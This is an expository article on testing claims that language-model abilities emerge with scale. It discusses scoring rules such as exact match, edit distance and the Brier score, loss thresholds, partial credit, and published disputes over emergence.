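# Testing claims that a new AI capability emerged with scale: scoring rules, partial credit, error patterns and transfer

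## What a claim of emergence asserts, and what a threshold crossing shows

In research on large language models, an emergent ability is one that larger models have and smaller models of the same kind lack. The usual evidence is a test that every small model fails and a large one passes. Since 2022 researchers have argued over what such a result shows. This matters in practice because developers and governments want to know what a model will be able to do before anyone trains it.

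A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on its parameters, which are numbers that start out random and that training adjusts. The training loss measures how poorly the model predicts the text it trains on, and it is high when the model gives little probability to the token that comes next. Researchers measure scale, the size of a training effort, by the number of parameters, the amount of data or the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in training. A model family is a set of models that a developer builds in nearly the same way at several sizes, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 family, whose largest member has 175 billion parameters.

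A scaling curve plots performance against scale. The curve for loss is smooth, and Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, cite loss curves that cover more than seven orders of magnitude. Scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule, change less regularly. On some benchmarks, the score stays at the chance level across several model sizes and then rises. The chance level is the score expected from guessing, which is 25% on questions with four options and close to zero when the model has to write out a number. A threshold crossing occurs when smaller models score near zero or near chance and a larger one scores clearly above that level.

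### The 2022 definition

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They add that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' performance curve. The idea goes back to the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued in his 1972 essay "More Is Different" that large collections of simple parts show properties that studying a few parts would not reveal.

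"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" includes arithmetic among its cases. On a set of problems in three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models showed the same jump at 68 billion. On Word in Context, a benchmark of word meaning, GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at 175 billion parameters. This lack of improvement led its developers to suggest that the architecture or the training objective might be to blame, but Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the major architectural changes they had proposed.

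An explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) points out that the short definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although Wei and colleagues clearly intend both. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) names the two properties sharpness, meaning that the ability seems to go from absent to present at once, and unpredictability, meaning that it does so at a scale nobody foresaw. Either property can occur without the other, since performance may rise sharply at a scale a forecaster expected, or gradually from a scale nobody expected.

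The definition also makes emergence depend on which models happen to exist. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) objects that the definition describes the shape of a graph and ignores the internal mechanism. If developers had only ever used large models, nobody would have seen small ones fail, and the ability would not have been called emergent. The threshold for an ability can also differ between model families. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which PaLM beat chance at 62 billion parameters while GPT-3 at 175 billion and LaMDA at 137 billion did not. They suggest better training data and architectural differences as possible reasons. A claim that an ability "emerges at 100 billion parameters" therefore applies to one model family trained in one way.

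### One crossing, three claims

Suppose a developer trains four models of one family and asks each to write 100 thirty-letter English phrases backwards. Under exact-match scoring, a phrase earns 1 if all thirty letters are right and 0 otherwise. The first three models score 0 and the fourth scores 40. The developer then scores each letter separately. Here are two invented sets of letter counts, either of which could produce those scores if letter errors are independent.

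| Parameters | Phrases right (of 100) | Letters right, steady case | Letters right, late case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0 | 64% | 64% |
| 4 billion | 0 | 75% | 67% |
| 16 billion | 0 | 86% | 70% |
| 64 billion | 40 | 97% | 97% |

The weakest claim is that the reported score rose sharply between two scales. This is true in both cases. In the steady case, nothing else changed abruptly. Each fourfold increase in size added 11 points, and a straight line through the first three models would have put the fourth at 97%. The third model could complete about one phrase in a hundred, but a test of 100 phrases would record no completions about one time in three.

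A stronger claim is that performance departed from trend, meaning that it rose faster than a curve fitted to the smaller models predicts, on a measure fine enough to show the difference. The late case qualifies, because the line through the first three models predicts 73%. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives a procedure for checking such claims. The tester rescores the answers with a continuous measure, fits the curve below the threshold, predicts the scale of the crossing, and compares that prediction with the jump that occurred. A break in the continuous measure would be evidence of a real discontinuity. The result still depends on which curve the tester fits, and many curves can fit three points.

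The strongest claim about the larger model is that it solves the task by a different procedure. Perhaps the smaller models mostly reproduce reversed fragments of common words, while the largest keeps track of position and copies letters from the end. Neither column of letter counts can settle this, because the curve can stay steady while a new procedure gradually takes over, or break because the old one improved quickly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), likewise calls an abrupt curve neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in Anderson's sense. The claim of a new procedure therefore doesn't imply the claim about the trend, and it needs its own evidence, such as results on nonsense strings, the kinds of mistakes each model makes, or measurements inside the network.

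Published figures can be just as ambiguous. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) repeats a standard example in which accuracy on three-digit addition is 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The score rose eightfold in the first step, which was little more than one doubling of size, and tenfold in the second, which was almost four doublings. Proportional growth therefore slowed, as it eventually must when a score cannot exceed 100%, although the last step looks sudden. The location of the threshold is also open to argument. Wei and colleagues put it at 13 billion parameters for three-digit arithmetic in GPT-3, but a reader looking for the big jump in these scores would put it at 175 billion.

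### What follows for forecasting and safety testing

If the score jumped while the underlying ability improved gradually, a forecaster with a finer measure could have predicted the crossing. This also matters for safety testing, because when a model scores zero on a pass-or-fail test of a dangerous skill, the next larger model may succeed. The jump can still matter to users because, as CSET notes, a model that almost completes a task is often not much more useful than one that cannot do it at all.

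CSET also notes that researchers devised the finer measures after they knew about the jumps, and that such measures are hard to devise in advance for complex tasks. Its example is a RAND Corporation experiment in which groups with and without a language model spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans for biological attacks. Such a task has no obvious equivalent to counting letters.

A departure from trend makes forecasting harder, because even good measurements on small models would give no reliable upper bound on the next model's capability. A developer would have to test each new model directly, preferably after modest increases in scale. Much of the concern about emergence in AI safety comes from this possibility, since a larger model might acquire a dangerous capability without warning. Schaeffer and colleagues describe that concern but doubt that the published cases support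 it.

If a larger model uses a different method from smaller ones, tests designed for the smaller models may no longer be reliable. Even if the small models fail on unfamiliar strings, the large one may not, so its score on familiar phrases may understate how widely it can apply the skill. Safeguards built around the small models' mistakes may also not fit the large model's. The method can change even when scores rise smoothly, so a smooth curve doesn't prove that earlier safety results still apply.

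The claim that "the model now understands addition" requires that the model has changed its method, that the new method captures how addition works, and that it succeeds on problems unlike those in the test. People often make such claims from the threshold crossing alone. Krakauer and colleagues would reserve even the word "emergence" for cases where a model succeeds at a task and also has new internal representations that summarize the details and help explain the success. They distinguish capability from intelligence using the example of a calculator, which contains many efficient procedures for arithmetic but cannot draw analogies between them or adapt one to a new purpose.

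This standard is demanding, and it matters to someone who claims to understand an ability, not to a forecaster who only wants to know next year's score. Berti and colleagues adopt a version of it. They ask whether a simple internal mechanism tracks the ability, whether intervening on that mechanism changes the behavior, and whether the mechanism explains the behavior without reference to individual weights. They report that most of the 137 abilities catalogued by Wei and colleagues have not been tested in this way. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the general problem, the difference between what models do and what anyone knows about how they do it.

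Public discussion has exaggerated both the claims of emergence and the case against them. CSET quotes a *60 Minutes* voiceover about some AI systems "teaching themselves skills", which is not part of any scientific definition of emergence. It also quotes the House Science Committee, which wrote that statistical analysis had "debunked" the 2022 paper. Schaeffer and colleagues had challenged the claims that abilities emerge sharply and unpredictably, but this does not settle whether larger models use different methods.

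### Explanations to exclude first

Before a crossing can support a claim about a new ability, the tester has to deal with some more ordinary explanations.

- The scoring rule may have produced the jump. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that all-or-nothing and similar metrics account for most of the published cases.
- There may be too few test items. A test of 100 questions cannot distinguish a model that never succeeds from one that succeeds once in a thousand attempts.
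- There may be too few model sizes. When Schaeffer and colleagues examined the GPT-3 family in March 2023, OpenAI offered four sizes, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next. A gradual rise anywhere in that gap would look like a leap. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) reports results consistent with a phase transition, then concedes that its limited range of models allows no definitive conclusion.
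- The large model may come from a lucky training run. Random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, differ from run to run, and developers seldom train a very large model twice. Berti and colleagues mention abilities for which some runs succeed and others fail, with few in between.
- The model may have learned the answer format. A larger model can be better at following instructions or at using the examples in a prompt while its skill at the task itself is no greater. Krakauer and colleagues cite this as a rival account of many emergent abilities.
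- The model may have met the test material in training. A larger training set has more room for the questions themselves, or for close copies of them.

Several of these can apply at once, and ruling one out doesn't rule out the others. In the invented example, counting letters addresses the scoring rule but would not reveal that the test phrases were in the largest model's training data.

Part of this list already appears in the theoretical literature as a routine requirement. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) treats emergence as a hypothesis about a stated series of models, set of questions and scoring function. He writes that the claim becomes stronger when it survives "metric, slice, prompt, and mechanism checks".

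The metric check replaces exact match with a continuous score, where one exists, to see whether the jump remains. The slice check separately plots subsets of the test, called slices, such as the easy and the hard questions. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. Over four model sizes, the easy half scores 80, 60, 40 and 40%, while the hard half scores 0, 20, 40 and 60%. The overall score stays at 40% for the first three sizes and then rises to 50%, although the hard half gained 20 points at every step.

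In the prompt check, the tester varies the wording and compares results with worked examples in the prompt, with instructions alone, and with neither. An ability that appears only with worked examples may be an ability to infer the task from them. In the mechanism check, the tester looks for a component inside the network that changes before the score does. Zhao wants evidence from intervention as well as correlation. Removing the component should remove the ability, and restoring it should bring the ability back. None of the four checks requires a second training run or a search of the training data for the test questions, so a claim could pass them all even if the result came from a lucky training run or from test questions that were in the training data.

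## How a scoring rule can turn steady progress into a jump

Schaeffer and colleagues base their case against the published jumps on a short algebraic argument that a steadily improving model family can produce an exact-match curve that stays near zero and then climbs.

### From loss to exact match

Suppose the loss on each token of an answer falls as a power law in the number of parameters, N:

loss = (N/c)^α

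Here c is the size at which the loss equals 1, and α is a negative number that sets how fast the loss falls. Schaeffer and colleagues chose this form for illustration, and another smooth decline would also work.

The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, so that probability is p = exp(−loss). A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and a loss of 0.05 to a probability of 0.95.

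If each token is right with probability p and errors are independent, an answer of L tokens passes exact match with probability p^L, which equals exp(−L × loss). The alternative score, token edit distance, counts the token replacements, insertions and deletions needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one. It averages about L(1 − p), so it falls linearly as p rises.

The table below applies both formulas to answers of 5 and 20 tokens. The sizes assume α = −0.5, so a model four times as large has half the loss.

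| Size (smallest = 1) | p | Exact match, L = 5 | Edit distance, L = 5 | Exact match, L = 20 | Edit distance, L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 3.1% | 2.5 | 0.0001% | 10 |
| 1.8 | 0.60 | 7.8% | 2.0 | 0.004% | 8 |
| 3.8 | 0.70 | 16.8% | 1.5 | 0.08% | 6 |
| 9.6 | 0.80 | 32.8% | 1.0 | 1.2% | 4 |
| 43 | 0.90 | 59.0% | 0.5 | 12.2% | 2 |
| 183 | 0.95 | 77.4% | 0.25 | 35.8% | 1 |

For 20-token answers, a tester who rounds to whole percentages would report scores of 0, 0, 0, 1, 12 and 36 percent for the six models, while the average number of wrong tokens per answer falls steadily from 10 to 1.

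Increasing the answer length L from 5 to 20 tokens has the same effect on exp(−L × loss) as quadrupling the loss. With α = −0.5, a model 16 times as large makes up for that, so on a logarithmic size axis the 20-token curve is the 5-token curve shifted right by a factor of 16. The small models look incapable because they sit on the flat left-hand end of the 20-token curve. A forecaster who had measured the 5-token curve could use it to predict the 20-token curve, as long as the assumptions held.

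Multiple-choice questions need a different account, because the model picks one option rather than producing a long string that has to be right. Zhao describes the general case, in which a test records only how often an underlying continuous score exceeds a threshold. The December 2023 Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* compares this to an athlete whose jumping height grows steadily while her chance of clearing a one-meter hurdle rises abruptly.

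The heights of the hurdles matter too. Suppose the height she can jump rises from 60 to 140 centimeters in steps of 20. If every hurdle is 110 centimeters high, she clears 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100% of the hurdles. If their heights range evenly from 50 to 150 centimeters, she clears 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%. All-or-nothing scoring of each question therefore makes the average jump only when many questions become solvable at about the same scale.

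### When errors are not independent

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false, but they keep it because the resulting curves resemble the published ones. Each token a language model writes depends on the tokens before it, so one mistake can spoil the rest of an answer. In an addition problem, a missed carry can also affect several digits.

Assuming that token errors are independent can lead to a large error in the predicted exact-match score. If a model gets 80% of tokens right (p = 0.8) on 20-token answers, it averages four wrong tokens per answer. Its exact-match score is 1.2% if the errors are independent, 80% if they all fall in one fifth of the answers, and zero if every answer contains exactly four.

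A larger model could go from 1% to 80% under exact match without making fewer token errors overall, for example if it had acquired a procedure that works on most problems and fails completely on the others. The average edit distance would not show this change. A smooth edit-distance curve is good evidence against a jump only if the errors are spread across answers in much the same way at every model size.

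### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the algebra on the GPT-3 family, including the InstructGPT versions that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. They collected answers to two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. They then scored the same answers in two ways, so any difference between the two curves had to come from the scoring.

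Performance jumped under exact match when the correct answer had four or five digits, but it improved steadily with model size under token edit distance. Answer length also affected both scores roughly as the formulas predict. Exact match fell by a similar factor with each extra digit, while edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length. With larger test sets, even the smallest models scored above chance.

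This is good evidence that exact match exaggerated the jump. It is weaker evidence that the underlying improvement was smooth, because the model family had only four sizes, with a wide gap between the two largest. Berti and colleagues point to irregularities in the edit-distance curves at several answer lengths. They also note that Schaeffer and colleagues claim a qualitative match between formula and data without giving error bounds or a statistical test.

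Neither edit distance nor exact match measures how close a model came to adding correctly. Edit distance can make a large error look small. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724, where a model that answers 2724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. According to an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), exact match has the opposite problem because it treats a one-digit error as no better than an enormous one.

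### The BIG-Bench analysis and the emergence score

Outside researchers could not query most of the other models in the emergence literature, so Schaeffer and colleagues turned to published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. If the abilities were real, they reasoned, a given model family should show a jump on a given task under every reasonable metric. They looked for jumps with a formula that the benchmark's developers had proposed:

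emergence score = sign × (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared steps)

A step is the change in score from one model size to the next. The sign is positive if the model with the highest score is larger than the model with the lowest. The formula compares the total change with the size of a typical step, so one large step among small ones gives a high value.

Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most 5 showed possible emergence. Since the formula only suggests emergence, Schaeffer and colleagues also used a list of cases that Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper, had annotated by hand. In that list, 4 metrics showed emergence, and 2 of them, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise.

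The concentration of emergence claims in a few metrics fits the scoring explanation, but it would be stronger evidence if all the metrics were equally common. A metric used for many tasks will have many claims of emergence regardless of how it converts progress into a score, and tasks with one exact answer naturally use exact match. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this objection by noting that BIG-Bench often applies several metrics to the same task, so real jumps should have appeared under the other metrics too.

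Berti and colleagues criticize the emergence score with a counterexample in which four models of increasing size score 5, 10, 20 and 90%. The steps between them are 5, 10 and 70 points, and the square root of the median squared step is 10. Dividing the total change of 85 points by 10 gives an emergence score of only 8.5, despite the 70-point jump. Berti and colleagues attribute a cutoff of 100 to Schaeffer and colleagues and argue that values from 20 to 100 might reasonably count too, but their own example falls below even 20.

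The formula has other problems that no cutoff would fix. A family of ten models that improves by the same amount at every step gets a value of 9, which is higher than the counterexample's. Small fluctuations in the low scores can also change the value greatly. Scores of 25.0, 25.1, 25.0 and 65% give 400, while 25, 27, 24 and 65% give about 14. If the small models all score exactly zero, the median step is zero and the formula has no finite value. The formula can pick out curves to examine, but it is a poor way to count how many abilities emerged.

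A curve can also jump by chance. Schaeffer and colleagues mention at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families. They put the number of combinations at roughly a million, although these figures multiply to about 88,000. Either number is large enough for some curves to jump by luck, and a researcher who presents only the most striking ones has not corrected for how many were examined.

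### Rescoring LaMDA with the Brier score

BIG-Bench includes the outputs of the LaMDA models, so Schaeffer and colleagues could do a second rescoring. They took tasks on which LaMDA showed a jump under multiple-choice grade and applied the Brier score instead. This score takes the difference between the probability the model gives each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, then squares the differences and adds them up, so a perfect score is zero. The jumps disappeared, and performance improved gradually with model size.

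Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, dispute what the gradual improvement means. On a test with four options, a model that always gives each option a probability of 25% has a Brier score of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A model that always puts all its probability on option A averages 1.5 if each letter is correct equally often. Neither model uses the question. A family of models that moved from always choosing A to giving every option 25% would therefore appear to improve greatly, from 1.5 to 0.75, without learning anything about the subject.

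Du and colleagues therefore treat 0.75 as the chance level and count only values below it as progress. They suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the LaMDA scores by the number of options, which would put chance at 0.25 for two options, 0.1875 for four and 0.16 for five. If so, only the largest LaMDA model did better than chance, the smaller ones had only become less confident in their wrong answers, and the threshold crossing still appeared under the new metric. The sample also contained only four tasks, and Berti and colleagues note that one of them showed no jump under the original metric either.

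### Producing jumps in vision models

Schaeffer and colleagues also set out to create abrupt gains with scale in image models, where they knew of none, by choosing suitable metrics.

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested autoencoders, which compress an image and then rebuild it. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then defined a "reconstruction ability" as the share of test images with an error below a fixed cutoff, and for some cutoffs this share rose abruptly. In two further experiments, networks classified handwritten characters and digits. Accuracy on single images improved in the usual way, but a rule that gave credit only when every image in a group was classified correctly produced a curve like those in the emergence papers.

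The experiments show that a metric can create a jump where none was visible before, but they don't establish whether metrics created the jumps in language models. The relevant evidence on that is the rescored GPT-3 and LaMDA results. Schaeffer and colleagues write that language models may well have emergent abilities and that their criticism concerns the cases in earlier papers.

### When only a complete answer is useful

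Some critics accept the algebra but disagree with the conclusion. Wei told Quanta Magazine that the earlier reports were sound because only the right answer matters for abilities like arithmetic.

Windows on Theory extends the argument to reasoning. In a long solution, one wrong step can make the later steps wrong too. The chance of finishing correctly is then roughly p^L, where p is the chance of getting each step right and L is the number of steps, so the all-or-nothing curve describes the task itself. If a model gets each of 20 steps right 80% of the time, it finishes about one attempt in a hundred. At 95% it finishes more than one in three, a difference users would notice regardless of how the loss had changed.

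This supports the claim that usefulness jumped, but it doesn't establish a departure from trend, because a forecaster with good data on the individual steps could have predicted the rise. However, Windows on Theory points out that people often don't know how to divide a hard task into predictable parts until someone has solved it. A developer may predict the next model's loss accurately and still not know which new tasks the model will complete.

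In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei gives this unpredictability as one reason to take emergence seriously. CSET's objection about hindsight supports this view, and a forecaster would also need a way to convert a smoother measure into the result users care about.

### Jumps under continuous metrics

The claim that every jump comes from the scoring would be false if some jumps remained under continuous metrics. Wei and colleagues checked this in 2022 on six BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA showed emergence. On all six, the loss on the correct answer improved across models whose ordinary score was still at chance. They still called the abilities emergent, because the improving loss could not be used to predict where the ordinary score would start to rise.

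Berti and colleagues list four tasks on which progress stays abrupt even under metrics that give partial credit: an arithmetic task, questions about the periodic table, French-to-English translation, and transcription into the phonetic alphabet. But such metrics may still be far from linear. The translation result used BLEU, which compares a translation with a reference by counting matching words and runs of up to four words. A run of four matches only if all four words are right, so BLEU can itself exaggerate a steady gain. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same problem in simulations of ROUGE-L-Sum, another measure of overlap between texts. Its score dropped sharply when the error rate per token rose from 5 to 10%.

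Measurements of loss avoid that difficulty. Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. When biographies made up less than a certain share of the text, a model memorized almost none of the facts in them, even after thousands of exposures to each one. Above that share, it began to learn them. A similar transition appeared as model size increased. Both transitions remained when Gu and colleagues measured loss on held-out text, so exact-match scoring cannot explain them. However, these experiments tested memorization of facts, while most claims of emergence concern skills such as arithmetic or reasoning.

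*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) responds to the criticism of threshold metrics by using continuous statistics of language, such as word length and vocabulary. Several of these statistics changed abruptly at the same point in training. This makes a metric artifact less likely, but the changes occurred during training rather than between models of different sizes. A sudden change in vocabulary is also quite different from a new ability to solve problems.

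### A tipping point in the loss

Du and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence for a departure from trend. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, saved a copy about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the copies on 12 datasets. On eight datasets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the training loss fell to about 2.2. Those four were two sets of exam questions (MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese) and two sets of math word problems (GSM8K and a Chinese translation of it).

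Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. On both metrics, performance began to beat chance at about the same loss as it did on accuracy. The Brier score, where lower is better, had improved somewhat before that point but was still above 0.75, the score for giving all four options equal probability.

The curves are flat until 2.2 and then climb gradually rather than jumping. This is still a departure from trend, because a line fitted to the earlier models would have predicted 25% on MMLU indefinitely. With 14,042 test questions, sampling error on MMLU is only about 0.4 percentage points, which leaves little room for a hidden improvement in accuracy before 2.2. The evidence is weaker for the math problems in GSM8K. Du and colleagues applied the continuous metrics only to the two exam benchmarks, so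 exact-match scoring could still explain the flat stretch on GSM8K.

Du and colleagues plotted these results against loss because size is an imperfect guide to how much a model has learned. A small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same loss as a larger model trained on less. They found that models with the same loss scored about the same whatever their size. When they plotted scores against computation instead, the curves for the three models separated on most tasks. Loss also accounts for cases such as LLaMA-13B, a Meta model that outperforms the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU because its developers used more training tokens and filtered the data better.

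Du and colleagues accordingly redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher training loss and present in models with lower loss. To convert a loss threshold into a size threshold, they use a standard scaling formula for a fixed amount of data:

loss = floor + (N₀/N)^α

In this version α is positive, N₀ is a constant, and the floor is the loss that remains however large the model becomes. A model's loss reaches a threshold η when N = N₀ × (η − floor)^(−1/α). Suppose N₀ is 1 billion, α is 0.25, the floor is 1.7 and the threshold is 2.2. The ability then appears at 16 billion parameters. If more training data lowers the floor to 1.6, it appears at 7.7 billion. The same loss threshold can therefore correspond to different model sizes under different training plans.

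Changing the horizontal axis can change a curve's steepness. In the first version of this example, reducing the loss from 2.2 to 2.1 takes about 2.4 times as many parameters, while going from 1.9 to 1.8 takes 16 times as many. A straight line plotted against loss therefore becomes a curve when plotted against model size. Models that score at chance do so on both charts, so the change of axis cannot have produced the flat stretch that Du and colleagues found.

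The value of 2.2 applies only to their setup, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developer divides it into tokens. The tipping point also has not been confirmed in other model families. Du and colleagues found that loss predicted scores in LLaMA and in Pythia, a family of open models, but Pythia's largest model never beats chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and Meta did not release LLaMA's intermediate copies. Berti and colleagues also cite work by Elhady and colleagues (2025) in which two models had matching loss but very different abilities after a change in the type of data. Training loss averages over every kind of document, so it can hide differences that matter for a particular task.

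### Why the wrong options matter

Considering the probabilities of the wrong options helps reconcile the smooth losses of Wei and colleagues with the flat scores of Du and colleagues. Suppose a model gives each of the letters A to D a probability of 2.5% and spreads the rest over other text. After more training, it has learned only that the answer should be a letter, so it gives each one 24%. The probability of the correct answer has risen almost tenfold, but the model still doesn't prefer it to the wrong options.

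Xia and colleagues reported that models improved smoothly at predicting the correct options in BIG-Bench. Du and colleagues object that the models' predictions of the incorrect options improved too, and that the two began to diverge only at the end of training. A smooth rise in the probability of the correct answer is therefore weak evidence that models are getting steadily better at choosing it.

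*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines each stage in scoring a multiple-choice answer. An evaluator starts with the log-likelihood of the correct answer, which is the logarithm of its probability among everything the model could write. The evaluator converts this to an ordinary probability, then divides it by the total probability of the available options, so the result also depends on the wrong options. Finally, the evaluator computes either the Brier score or accuracy, which is 1 if the correct option has the highest share and 0 otherwise.

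They used five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For every question, they calculated the correlation between the score and the amount of computation across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used the log-likelihood, but for only 40% after they divided by the total probability of the available options. Switching to the Brier score made little further difference, and switching to accuracy lowered the correlations again. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

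Suppose a model gives the correct option on a four-option question a probability of 0.4, and its answer is the option with the highest probability. If the three wrong options share the remaining 0.6 equally, each has 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If one wrong option has all 0.6, the model answers incorrectly. Even a perfect prediction of the correct option's probability is therefore not enough to predict the score.

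This finding qualifies the 2023 paper, by the same lead author, in which switching to the Brier score appeared to restore smooth and predictable progress. The later study found that the Brier score cannot recover predictability already lost in the calculation, because it too depends on the probabilities given to the wrong options. However, the LaMDA curves are averages for whole tasks, while the correlations describe single questions. A benchmark average can rise smoothly even when scores on many individual questions change erratically.

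Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues nevertheless warn that averaging will not remove the difficulty. Accuracy on a question depends on whether any one wrong option becomes more probable than the correct one, and the average probability of the wrong options does not reliably show whether this happens. They suggest fitting a separate trend to every option of every question. This may be feasible because the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tend to rise together as computation increases, but for a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude. Nobody had yet shown that such trends could predict a larger model's score.

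### What a rescoring can settle

If the same answers produce a jump under exact match and a steady rise under a more gradual measure, the jump alone is not evidence of a departure from trend. The strength of this conclusion depends on the second measure. Edit distance may not reflect a change in how errors cluster, the Brier score can improve because a model has become less confident, and log-likelihood can improve because the model has learned the answer format.

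Any rising curve can also be made straight after the fact by stretching the vertical axis in the right places. A tester can guard against this by choosing the measure in advance and using it to predict the large model's results. For a task with 20-token answers, the tester would measure p in the small models, extend its trend to the large one, and calculate the expected exact match and edit distance. If both predictions hold, steady improvement explains the jump. If exact match is much higher than predicted but edit distance is as expected, the errors have probably become concentrated in fewer answers. If edit distance is also much better than predicted, p itself has departed from the trend.

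A jump that remains under a continuous measure deserves more attention, provided the tester has marked the chance level on that measure's scale. But the jump may still come from a lucky training run. Berti and colleagues report that the split between successful and failed runs can persist under a continuous loss.

No rescoring can identify the method behind an answer, just as the letter counts could not in the example of the reversed phrases.

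## Partial credit: what it reveals and how it can mislead

Partial credit is a score for the correct parts of an answer or the completed steps of a task. It can reveal progress that all-or-nothing scoring hides, as token edit distance did for GPT-3's arithmetic. It can also suggest progress toward an ability when the model has only learned the easy parts of the problem.

What counts as a part depends on the task. In arithmetic, the parts are digits or tokens. The model writes all of them on every problem, so accuracy can be measured at each position. When an agent (a model that acts through software tools) works through a fixed sequence, the parts are steps. An agent that gets stuck at step 10 never attempts step 11, so its score shows how far it got but not whether it could have done the later steps. Office and programming tasks often have sub-tests that check the finished work for separate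 requirements. An agent can meet these in any order, and the starting files may already meet some of them.

### Predicting the whole answer from its parts

A tester can use scores for the parts to predict the all-or-nothing score, then compare the prediction with the observed score. Suppose a model is tested on addition problems with four-digit answers, and its accuracy on the digits, from left to right, is 0.99, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.95. The average is 0.76. If errors in different positions are independent, the chance that all four digits are right is 0.99 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.95, or about 0.28.

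These accuracies also mean that the exact-match score must lie between 0.04 and 0.50. It cannot exceed 0.50, the accuracy on the weakest digit. The four error rates add up to 0.96, so at most 96% of answers can contain an error, and at least 4% must be entirely right.

If the observed exact-match score is 0.28, the digit accuracies are enough to explain it. This doesn't prove that errors at different positions are independent, since some could tend to occur together and others apart, and the two effects could cancel.

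A score of 0.50 means that whenever the third digit is right, the other three are right too. Half the answers are perfect, and in the other half the digit accuracies are 0.98, 0.20, 0 and 0.90. The model may have a procedure that works on some problems, such as those with few carries, and make rough guesses on the rest.

A score of 0.05 is close to the minimum. The second and third digits are both right in only about a tenth of the answers, compared with three tenths if the errors were independent. Two partly learned skills may be interfering with each other, but the tester should first check for a scoring fault. The same gap will appear if the exact-match rule rejects answers with commas and the digit score ignores commas.

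With 100 test problems, a model with a true score of 0.28 could score about 0.09 higher or lower by chance, so a score of 0.05 or 0.50 would clearly differ from 0.28.

Differences in difficulty can also push the observed score above the product of the digit accuracies. Suppose half the problems are so easy that the model gets every digit right, and on the other half it gets each digit right with probability 0.5. Average digit accuracy is 0.75, and the product for four digits is 0.32. The exact-match score is 0.53, because the easy half contributes 0.50 and the hard half 0.03. To avoid this error, the tester can calculate the product separately for groups of similar problems and average the results.

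To test a claim about emergence, the tester repeats the comparison at every model size. Suppose the small models' scores match the product of their digit accuracies, but a larger model with similar digit accuracies scores 0.50 instead of the predicted 0.28. That would justify checking whether the larger model uses a different method.

### Credit for the easy parts

Partial credit misleads mainly when it rewards parts of an answer that don't require the new skill. For example, 4,837 × 6,294 = 30,444,078. Rounding the factors to 4,800 and 6,300 gives 30,240,000, which has the correct first two digits. Multiplying the final digits, 7 and 4, gives 28, which has the correct last digit. A model that used these shortcuts and guessed the other five digits at random would average 44% of the per-digit credit but get the whole answer right only once in 100,000 problems.

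If a family of models gradually learned the shortcuts, its score would rise from 10%, the score for guessing, to 44%. The curve would look like steady progress toward learning to multiply, even though no model had learned to combine the partial products that determine the middle digits.

Neural networks can learn the easier digits of an answer before the rest. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, to multiply a five-digit number by a single digit. It learned the first and last digits of the product faster than the others. The last digit needs no carry, and the first depends only on the carry from the position before it.

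Partial credit is evidence of a claimed ability only if getting the credited parts right requires some of that ability. A tester can check this with a simple program that uses only the shortcuts. A model must exceed that program's score, 44% in the example above, before its partial credit counts as progress.

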